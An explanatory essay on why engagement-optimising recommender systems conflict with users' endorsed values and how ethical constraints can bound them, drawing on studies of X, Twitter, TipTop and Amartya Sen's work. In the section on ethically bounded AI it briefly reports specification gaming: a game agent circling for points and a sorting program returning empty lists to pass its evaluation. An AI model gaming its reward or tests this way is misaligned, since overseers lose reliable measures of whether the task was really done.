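# Recommender systems and moral values: why they conflict, and how to bound recommendations by ethical constraints

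## What a recommender system optimises, and what an ethical constraint adds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Recommender systems choose the films on a streaming service's home page, the posts in a social media feed and the products that an online shop suggests. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) points out that, unlike search engines, they often work without a query. This is useful for news, for example, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

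Accurately predicting what someone will respond to is not enough to decide what a recommender system should show them. For example, a child may love a film that a parent would never allow. An ethical constraint limits what the system may recommend, based on values, norms or law.

### From catalogue to list

A recommender system works in three steps. It first narrows a catalogue, which can hold billions of items, to a manageable set of candidates. It then predicts a response score for each candidate, and finally sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. Large platforms often re-rank the sorted list. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the aims of re-ranking.

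Platforms split the work up because a page has to load quickly. Fast models discard most of the catalogue before slower, more accurate ones evaluate the rest. Engineers have begun to merge these models. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) runs retrieval and two rounds of ranking as tasks of a single neural network, but it still narrows the selection in stages. On X (formerly Twitter), each request starts with a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 are shown, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through X's published code.

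### What the predictions learn from

To predict a response, the system needs records of past responses. Explicit feedback is what people give deliberately to express a preference, such as a star rating or a thumbs down. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as a click, a purchase or a film watched to the end. Ratings are the clearer signal, but most people rarely give them, so behavioural data is far more plentiful. Behaviour is also easy to misread. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives examples: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a present, and a person may have ignored an item only because they never saw it.

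Users' behaviour is also harder to interpret because some of it is meant to influence the recommendations. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). Many deliberately steered their feeds through behaviour that the literature had treated as natural and unplanned, such as clicking on a post to get more like it. They did this particularly to add variety and to make the recommendations more relevant. A fast swipe may therefore express dislike or just a wish for a change, and the two look the same in the log.

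Collaborative filtering turns these records into predictions by way of other people. It rests on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Suppose that a film service has an account for a nine-year-old, who has not yet seen a certain horror film. Two other users have rated it. One has agreed closely with the child's past ratings (a similarity of 0.9) and gave the film five stars. The other has agreed much less (0.3) and gave it three. The average, weighted by similarity, is

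(0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 4.5 stars,

or 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The figures for this account are illustrative, here and below.)

That sum includes nothing about what happens in the film. This is a strength, because the method works equally well for songs or shoes without any description of them. But it also means that the calculation doesn't account for a parent's objection to horror. Content-based filtering, the main alternative, does use attributes such as genre, and many services combine the two methods. Content-based filtering would not help the parent much either, because if the child enjoyed the last frightening film, the genre label moves the next one up the list.

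### From engagement to reward

A learning system needs a single number to maximise, called its reward, and somebody has to decide how to compute it. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, point out that "finding good items" is too vague an instruction to build from. The designer must first specify the options, what counts as a good recommendation and how to measure success. A shop may count purchases, and a news site may count clicks. Clicks, likes, time spent watching and other observable responses to an item are called engagement.

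X's feed, for example, uses a model to predict the probability that a given viewer will like a post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes a post's score as the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the weights in the August 2026 release: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

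Take a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report from this viewer. Leaving out the other terms, it scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.13. A second post has a 4% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.117, or about 0.30. The second post ranks higher in the feed, although the viewer is five times as likely to report it. The weight of −234 is large, but it multiplies a very small probability. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects the misreading that one actual report cancels 468 actual likes.

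### Preferences, endorsed values and constraints

A preference is a person's ranking of options by how much they want them, and recommenders mostly infer it from behaviour. An endorsed value is a standard that the person accepts on reflection, whether or not their behaviour follows it. For example, someone may believe in civil debate and still reply to every provocation. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

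An ethical constraint need not come from the person who receives the recommendation, and it works differently from a preference. Milano and colleagues distinguish two ways a recommender can do wrong. It can reduce someone's utility, which designers can measure and trade off, or it can violate someone's rights, which usually set qualitative limits on what one may do. A poor film suggestion slightly reduces the viewer's utility. Leaking sensitive information about the viewer violates their rights, and better suggestions do not make up for it.

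The nine-year-old's parent forbids horror and war films when setting up the account. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, use a similar parent to motivate an algorithm that learns limits from examples. Here the parent states the rule directly, and the service has four films to choose from.

| Film | Genre | Predicted reward | Parent permits it? |
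|---|---|---|---|
| *Midnight Attic* | Horror | 0.90 | No |
| *The Iron Trench* | War | 0.80 | No |
| *Robot Picnic* | Animation | 0.70 | Yes |
| *Otter River* | Nature documentary | 0.50 | Yes |

The limit changes the top choice from *Midnight Attic* to *Robot Picnic*, which has a predicted reward 0.20 lower. The unconstrained system picks the film *k* with the highest reward *r(k)* in the catalogue *K*, while the constrained system applies the same function *r* only to films in the permitted set *A*, a subset of *K*. The child still wants to see *Midnight Attic*, and the prediction that the child would enjoy it may be accurate.

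Such a limit is called exogenous because it comes from outside the reward, so a higher reward does not change it. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe their constraints as "independent of the reward function". One way to check this is to raise the reward and see whether what is permitted changes. If new ratings raise *Midnight Attic* from 0.90 to 0.99, the last column of the table does not change. X's weight on reports fails this check because it multiplies a prediction of whether the viewer will report the post. A viewer who is unlikely to report a cruel post therefore gets it with hardly any deduction. The deduction depends on what the viewer will object to, which may have little to do with whether the post is wrong.

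A limit can come from outside the reward without being an ethical constraint. X also removes duplicates, old posts and paywalled posts that the viewer cannot open, and these removals involve no moral principle.

Rossi and Mattei (2018) named the general idea in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. An ethically bounded system is free to find its own way to a goal, but only within boundaries set by ethical principles, which take priority over subjective preferences. Rossi and Mattei, citing the economist Amartya Sen, model this on the way people already restrict their choices by "exogenous priorities". They worry about systems that reach a goal by unacceptable means. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points, instead of racing. Another is a sorting program that always returned an empty list, because the evaluation counted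 an empty list as sorted.

The horror film is a clearer case than either of these. The boat's score measured racing badly, so a better score would have fixed the problem. The parent objects to the film even though its score may measure the child's enjoyment very well.

### Where the limits come from

Some limits come from the user's own values. A person who is trying to stop gambling may want a service to leave out betting offers, even when they would click on one. Milano and colleagues describe an early design by Tang and Winoto in which users adjust an "ethical filter" that screens items before the system can recommend them. A drawback of such filters is that when a user asks to exclude some kind of content, the platform learns that they may find it distressing.

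Other limits come from a guardian or a professional. Besides the parent's case, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a doctor who may not want a decision-support system to recommend a drug that typically works, because of its effect on the patient's quality of life. In both cases, the person who sets the limit and the person subject to it may disagree. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether the platform may, or must, thwart the person's expressed intention to watch the videos, but leave the question open. Nobody has appointed the platform as a guardian, though it may be the only party able to act as one.

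Other norms protect people besides the user. Rossi and Mattei compare them to the rules of the road, where a driver may want to get home as fast as possible but the speed limit exists largely to protect everyone else. A recommender also affects content producers and people who never use it. Stray and colleagues note that a system for promoting job openings can discriminate if it ignores how the openings are distributed across legally protected groups. The people who see the advertisements may be satisfied, so their clicks will not reveal the problem. Researchers have not always looked for it either. Milano and colleagues found that most of the literature they reviewed judged ethical impact from the standpoint of the person receiving the recommendation.

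Law is the remaining source. It often overlaps with the norms, but a platform cannot opt out of it. X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts differently if they come from accounts the viewer follows. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the programmers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above the filter.

### Where a limit can enter

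Engineers can apply the parent's rule at several points, and the child may see different things depending on which they choose.

One method is to remove horror and war films from the catalogue before the system scores anything. X does this with posts that contain words the viewer has muted or come from accounts the viewer has blocked. The method depends on accurate labels, so a horror film that the service has filed under "family adventure" gets through.

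They can instead change the reward by subtracting a penalty from the score of each forbidden film. A penalty of 0.25 lowers *Midnight Attic* to 0.65 and *The Iron Trench* to 0.55. *Robot Picnic* now comes first, as the parent wants, but both forbidden films still rank above *Otter River*, so a child who scrolls down will find them.

A third option is to let the system order all four films and remove the forbidden ones at the end. If the screen has room for two films and the system has passed on only its top two, the child sees an empty screen. X avoids this problem by selecting 50 posts in order to show 35, so its late checks can drop some. Those checks cover deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, and they are harder to inspect than the score. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (August 2026) that X published the parameters that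 weigh the different signals but withheld the systems that predict whether a post might break its rules. X said bad actors could use those systems to get round the rules.

Finally, a limit can apply to the sequence of recommendations over time. The parent may be happy with any one cartoon but object to six in a row, or may allow one adventure film a week. The system can't detect a breach of such a limit by checking each film on its own, so it needs a record of what the child has already watched. If it recommends an adventure film on Monday, it can't recommend another until the following week.

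## How a recommender comes to suggest what its user disapproves of

The parent in the earlier example objected to a film on a child's behalf, but adults often disapprove of what a recommender picks for them too. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed a small online sample of Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. For 34 of the 38 respondents, the news they said they wanted differed from the posts they engaged with. Participants who wanted high-quality news often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores as unreliable. They blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality.

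A recommender can come to suggest things its user disapproves of because of the data it learns from and what its reward leaves out, even if the platform doesn't intend it.

### Behaviour read as approval

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that social media platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained. They predict engagement and treat it as a sign of what each person wants. Morewedge (2024) warns in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* that this builds human biases into the algorithm.

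People engage with posts for reasons other than approval. Someone may reply to a post because it appals them, and the recommender counts the reply in the post's favour. This matters a good deal on X, where a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic human values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these labels with each user's own priorities. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the values in the same order, and −1 that the orders were opposite. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that the user followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified. Users had chosen accounts that broadly suited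 their values, and the algorithm then favoured the posts that suited them less.

The same researchers looked at what users did in the following 24 hours. The posts they reposted matched their values fairly well (0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans), as did the posts they liked (0.25 and 0.22), but the posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 and 0.06). Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a user replies to a post to argue with it, gets more posts like it and argues with those too. They haven't tested this causally, and the labelled engagement data covers only 961 actions by 149 people. In their replication, the amplified values still conflicted with those of Democrats (−0.20) but matched those of Republicans very slightly (0.04).

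### Quick reactions outnumber considered ones

Suppose a woman lingers on 60 celebrity stories in a week, then asks for fewer of them in response to a single survey question. The recommender now has 60 examples in favour of celebrity stories and one against.

Real platforms face the same imbalance. They collect survey answers and clicks on buttons such as "Show less", but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that platforms have too few of these responses to predict them well, so engagement still dominates the ranking. Much of that engagement is passive, such as pausing on a post, and psychologists suspect that quick, intuitive reactions reflect people's biases more than deliberate choices do.

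A platform could partly offset the imbalance by giving rare signals more weight. X, for example, weights replies heavily, although they made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the data Epstein and colleagues collected. But if a platform has few survey answers to learn from, it will often wrongly predict what a person would say about a new post, and a heavier weight makes those errors count for more.

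### Shared tastes, different values

Collaborative filtering adds another problem, because people who like the same things may disagree about what is right. Take a recipe service with three users. Mira and Carla are vegetarians, and Ben eats meat. (The people and ratings are invented.)

| User | Lentil soup | Mushroom risotto | Apple tart | Chickpea curry | Beef stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5 | 4 | 5 | not rated | not rated |
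| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | not rated |

The service compares Mira with the others on the three dishes that all of them have rated. It calculates similarity as 1 minus the average gap in stars divided by 4, the largest possible gap. Ben's ratings are identical to Mira's, so his similarity is 1. Carla differs by two stars each time, so hers is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The predicted ratings for Mira are then

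chickpea curry: (1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 3.3 stars

beef stew: 5 stars, from Ben alone.

The service recommends beef stew to Mira, a vegetarian. Carla shares Mira's objection to meat, but she has never cooked the stew and so has not rated it. Ratings of meat dishes come mostly from people who are happy to eat meat, so the objection hardly appears in the data. Even if Carla gave the stew one star in protest, the stew's predicted rating would fall only to (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 3.7 stars, still higher than the curry's.

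The service could also use information about the dishes and the people, much as an algorithm described in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* does to choose anti-smoking announcements for smokers. That would help if Mira never opened a meat recipe, but each time she gives in and opens one, the service has more reason to recommend another, as with the child's horror films.

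A problem like Mira's may occur on X, where a user's feed can draw on what everyone else engages with. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A Democrat whose feed depends on this engagement is therefore more likely to see posts that conflict with their values.

### People outside the reward

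The reward usually counts only the responses of the person who sees the item. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied TipTop (a pseudonym), a large Indian video platform similar to TikTok that ranks posts to maximise the time people spend on it. Over a month, the average user with the normal feed saw 19 posts that Kalra classed as toxic, meaning abusive political posts of the kind that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. Harm to the people attacked, who may never open the app, does not lower a post's score.

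Kalra replaced TipTop's personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the personalised feed. The random feed cut the number of toxic posts people saw by 27% and the time they spent on the platform by 35%. For each rupee of advertising revenue that TipTop lost, an average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. TipTop loses the revenue but gains nothing from the reduction in toxic posts, so it has little reason to make the change.

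With random selection, users who had previously seen very little toxic content saw 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, because the personalised feed had been showing them fewer of the posts they didn't want.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could make people worse off even if it cared only about their welfare, so greed for attention need not be the whole explanation. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it out of kindness, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

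In one model, a user sees one item after another and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

The model has four quantities:

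- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this property "moreishness".

A session falls into two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the content. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net benefit of *v* − *W*. The reflective self then loses interest, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives

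expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

Let *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. The reflective self then wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each. Suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

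| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items per session | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can see the second column but not the third, so each change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

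The platform could also have reached an average of 15 items per session by keeping *p* at 0 and improving content enough to raise *q* from 0.9 to 14/15, but the net benefit would then be 7.5. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made. A well-meaning outsider who builds a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by what the user engages with has the same problem.

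Under this model, platforms shouldn't necessarily remove everything moreish, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, so that it equals 1.5 + 0.4*p* instead of 1.5. More engagement then makes the user happier up to *p* = 0.5, where they consume 11 items and get a net benefit of 6, compared with 5 when nothing is moreish. Engagement peaks at *p* ≈ 0.90, where they consume nearly 19 items and again get no net benefit.

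Two of the model's assumptions matter for what follows. The first is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which the modellers chose rather than derived. The second is that people can judge roughly how much good the app does them. Someone who overestimates this would keep using the app even if it left them worse off.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten in the personalised feed and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The second set already reflects whom people choose to follow, so it helps separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of those choices. Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random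 order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets in the personalised feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and more partisanship and hostility towards the other political side (both 0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading tweets from the personalised feed, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD).

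Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the comparison tweets (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less than the comparison political tweets (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the personalised feed. The gap between engagement and endorsed values therefore seems to depend on a tweet's subject.

Next, the researchers built a third feed from people's stated preferences. They scored each person's 20 or so tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like them, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the personalised one. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

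Asking people what they want can therefore help with posts they disapprove of, but it does much less to protect people they dislike. The exercise was also limited by its small pool of twenty tweets. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

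### Recommending what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders to compare. They first had 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles on how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict the first rating and another to predict the second.

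In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each responded to 42 posts and then received one recommendation from ten other articles. Some got the article they were predicted to actually want most, some got their predicted ideal, and a control group got one at random. For many people the two predicted articles were the same, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so that the ratings didn't come only from people who wanted to read it.

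| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Both recommenders beat random choice on every measure. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. People chose the ideal recommender's articles less often and enjoyed them less, but thought the articles had done them more good.

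The training data suggests that recommending the article people would ideally prefer can sacrifice little of their actual preference. When Khambatta and colleagues simulated the two recommendations for people whose top picks differed, the ideal article scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the actual pick on ideal preference, and about 4 points lower on actual preference.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one article on one occasion. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed, which makes the contrast larger than it would be in an ordinary catalogue. Nobody paid for the service or came back to it; the last two rows of the table record what people said they would do.

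### Field experiments on real feeds

Switching off X's algorithmic feed had no significant effect on the well-being of people who were used to it, according to an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). If an engagement-based feed mostly wastes people's time, switching it off should make them feel better, and the experiment had a chance to detect this. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on well-being.

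The extra engagement did not make people measurably happier or unhappier, which counts against strong claims that engagement tracks welfare and strong claims that it does harm. Hostility between supporters of the two parties didn't change, but some political opinions did, which raises the separate problem of recommenders that change what people want.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants got either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives meant to improve relations between political opponents or to add reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties very slightly, by about 0.03 SD. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit,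 but rose by 19 on X.

The increase on X is surprising if one assumes that the platform's ranking already maximizes the time users spend there. Stray and colleagues conclude that what is good for society and what is good for business need not always conflict. But participants reported no change in well-being, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04 SD), mainly in the groups whose feeds contained added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. These feeds followed the researchers' idea of a healthier feed, which users may not have shared. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones.

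A feed can instead follow what each user asks for. *Compass* (2026) tests a system that labels videos by what a user has said they want to see more of or avoid. Its users got more of the content they had asked for, and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it, than users of another filtering system did. The trial had only 15 participants, and people tend to watch more of whatever they are shown, but the participants did watch the videos they had said they wanted.

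### Does behaviour reveal what people really want?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people give up time to watch a video but can answer a survey by describing themselves as they would like to be, without giving up anything. On this view, a person who asks for serious journalism but watches celebrity gossip really wants the gossip, and a platform that relied on the survey would misjudge what that person wants.

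Kalra's experiment supports part of this defence. Users shown random posts for a month became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they came across one. If the algorithm had created their appetite for hateful posts, that month might have weakened it. Those who had seen the most toxic content beforehand viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind and reported spending more time on other platforms. Political attitudes did not shift detectably. Kalra estimates that cutting people's exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces their sharing of such posts by only 0.16%.

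So some people do seek out hateful content, and an algorithm isn't simply pushing it on them. The 35% fall in time spent is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because random selection also removed the romantic and religious posts that users enjoyed. People can also want something they disapprove of, as the guest who keeps eating chips does.

Two findings count against the claim that survey answers reflect flattering self-images. In the Twitter audit, participants mostly asked for fewer tweets from opponents but kept tweets attacking those opponents. People who wanted to look good would surely have asked for thoughtful tweets from the other side. On X, replies and reposts are both public, so a wish to look good should affect both, but only reposts matched people's stated values well.

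To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim and colleagues asked 20 of their participants to design a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. The participants' feeds were of higher quality than an engagement-maximising one, and they found them more satisfying. Designing for someone else removes some of that pressure, but people may prescribe for others what they wouldn't choose for themselves. The researchers had also excluded the four respondents who showed no gap, so the exercise can't show how common these views are.

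A better reply to the defence is that different behaviours can reflect different preferences. In the model of the two selves, the impulsive self often decides whether to watch the next item, but the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Coming back next month is therefore behaviour that is closer to a considered judgement than a click is. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. This suggests that the answers reflect more than vanity.

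Even so, surveys don't replace behavioural data. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people often know which option they prefer but can't explain how they arrived at that preference. It recommends combining self-reports with clicks and other signals, such as search queries and how quickly people interact with an item. People also forget to mention some of their preferences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview drew out preferences that most participants had left out of their written descriptions of an ideal feed, and they approved the additions. But the interview didn't establish which preferences mattered most, and the shorter written descriptions sometimes led to a better ranking.

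Better surveys would bring recommendations closer to what users endorse. They would help Muslims in India less, because some TipTop users who seek out posts attacking Muslims may also endorse those posts. Honest answers from these users would give the platform more reason to recommend such posts.

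## Why a moral limit is not just another preference

Protecting people from attacks that users endorse requires a limit that comes from outside those users' preferences. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work Rossi and Mattei draw on, spent decades arguing against an assumption in economics similar to the objection that moral views are just preferences and that a good enough model of preferences would already include them.

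### One ranking for every purpose

Economists often define a preference by what a person chooses. If someone takes *x* when they could have had *y*, they have "revealed" a preference for *x*, and economists assign *x* a higher utility, a number that merely records this preference. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that anyone who chooses consistently will then appear to maximise their own utility, whether egoist or "raving altruist". He objects that choices are not the only evidence of what people want, and that a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

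*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think should be done and describe what they do. Sen says that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A recommender that treats each click as a preference makes the same assumptions as these economists.

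Suppose Mira, the vegetarian on the recipe service, likes the taste of beef stew best, then chickpea curry, then lentil soup. Her moral ranking puts both vegetarian dishes above the stew. Her cooking last month ranks curry first, stew second and soup last, because she gave in and cooked the stew a few times. All three rankings are accurate, but a service that stores one number per dish can represent only one of them.

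Keeping two rankings is not enough either. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that the economist John Harsanyi had already separated a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones. Sen welcomed this distinction but objected that it gives no basis for choosing between the two when they conflict. He proposed to express moral judgements by ranking the rankings. Mira might put her moral ranking first, her actual behaviour second and her taste third. She would be admitting that her behaviour falls short of her moral standards but is better than simply following her taste.

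Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two political opponents meet on a social media platform, and each can either stay civil or jeer. The table shows three ways one of them might rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Self-interested | Civil if the other is | Always civil |
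|---|---|---|---|
| I jeer, the other stays civil | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both stay civil | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both jeer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| I stay civil, the other jeers | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the self-interested ranking, jeering is better whatever the other person does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1). So two self-interested people both jeer, and each gets an outcome worth 2. If both act as if they had the always-civil ranking in the last column, they both stay civil, which is worth 3 to each even by their self-interested rankings. They can therefore judge the always-civil ranking morally better than the self-interested one without pretending it describes what they want.

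Ranking the rankings doesn't remove the temptation, though. If one person stays civil, the other still does better by jeering, so something has to make people act on the ranking they consider better.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's answer is commitment. His argument in *Rational Fools* depends on distinguishing this motive from narrow self-interest and sympathy, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects your own. If learning that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you will feel better if you help to stop it. Commitment means acting because you think something is wrong, even if it doesn't make you feel any worse, and even if acting goes against your own interests.

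Sen calls actions based on sympathy egoistic, because the person who helps also gains. But commitment isn't necessarily the only unselfish motive. In a study of Sen's concept of sympathy and how others have interpreted it, Peacock finds that altruism can fit either sympathy or commitment, depending on how one defines altruism.

Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. This reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. If he would have taken it out of commitment to good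 manners, he still wanted the large apple.

A recommender can detect sympathy from people's reactions. Someone who finds videos of animal cruelty distressing will swipe past them, so the recommender will predict less engagement with similar videos. Commitment is harder to detect, because a person can find a video gripping and still think that nobody should film such things. Their viewing time accurately measures their interest but doesn't measure their objection. Mira's objection to beef doesn't depend on whether she likes the taste, so predicting her taste more accurately will never reveal it.

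### The person who never takes the largest slice

Commitment can also make a person's choices look inconsistent. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) describes a person who chooses from a menu *S* in two steps. They first restrict themselves to a permitted subset *K*(*S*), then choose the best option in it according to their preference ranking *R*.

Suppose a dinner guest always prefers a bigger slice of cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest one on the plate. Then *R* ranks bigger slices higher, and *K*(*S*) contains every slice except the largest.

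| Slices on the plate (*S*) | Permitted slices (*K*(*S*)) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g, 120 g | 100 g | 100 g |
| 100 g, 120 g, 140 g | 100 g, 120 g | 120 g |

The guest always follows one simple rule, but no fixed set of utilities fits both choices. The first choice requires the 100 g slice to have a higher utility than the 120 g slice, and the second requires the opposite. The guest breaks a standard condition of rational choice, that the best option on a long menu must still be the best when other options are removed.

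A recommender would still try to fit the data. One common method, the logit model, gives each item a positive weight and predicts that a person will choose it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. Let the weights of the three slices be *a*, *b* and *c*, from smallest to largest. If the guest has seen each menu ten times, the model gives their record the probability

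[*a*/(*a* + *b*) × *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*)]^10.

To make this as large as possible, the system moves *c* towards 0 and sets *a* equal to *b*. The guest likes the 140 g slice best and prefers 120 g to 100 g, but these values imply that the guest has no interest in the 140 g slice and likes the other two equally. In the model, the guest is also equally likely to choose either of the two smaller slices, although the guest's rule settles that choice every time.

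These errors lead to bad recommendations. If the guest orders a single slice from a bakery, where taking the large slice deprives nobody, the system still won't suggest it. Removing an option that the guest never chooses can also change what they do choose. If the system removes the largest slice from the dinner menu, the 120 g slice becomes the largest, and the guest ends up with 100 g.

Sen argues that preferences may also depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. The guest who would never reach for the largest slice may be delighted if the host puts it on their plate. A viewer may watch a trashy programme that starts automatically but refuse to select it from a list. A log that counts autoplayed and selected programmes alike as views does not record this difference. Mira's commitment is different because she would refuse the stew whoever served it.

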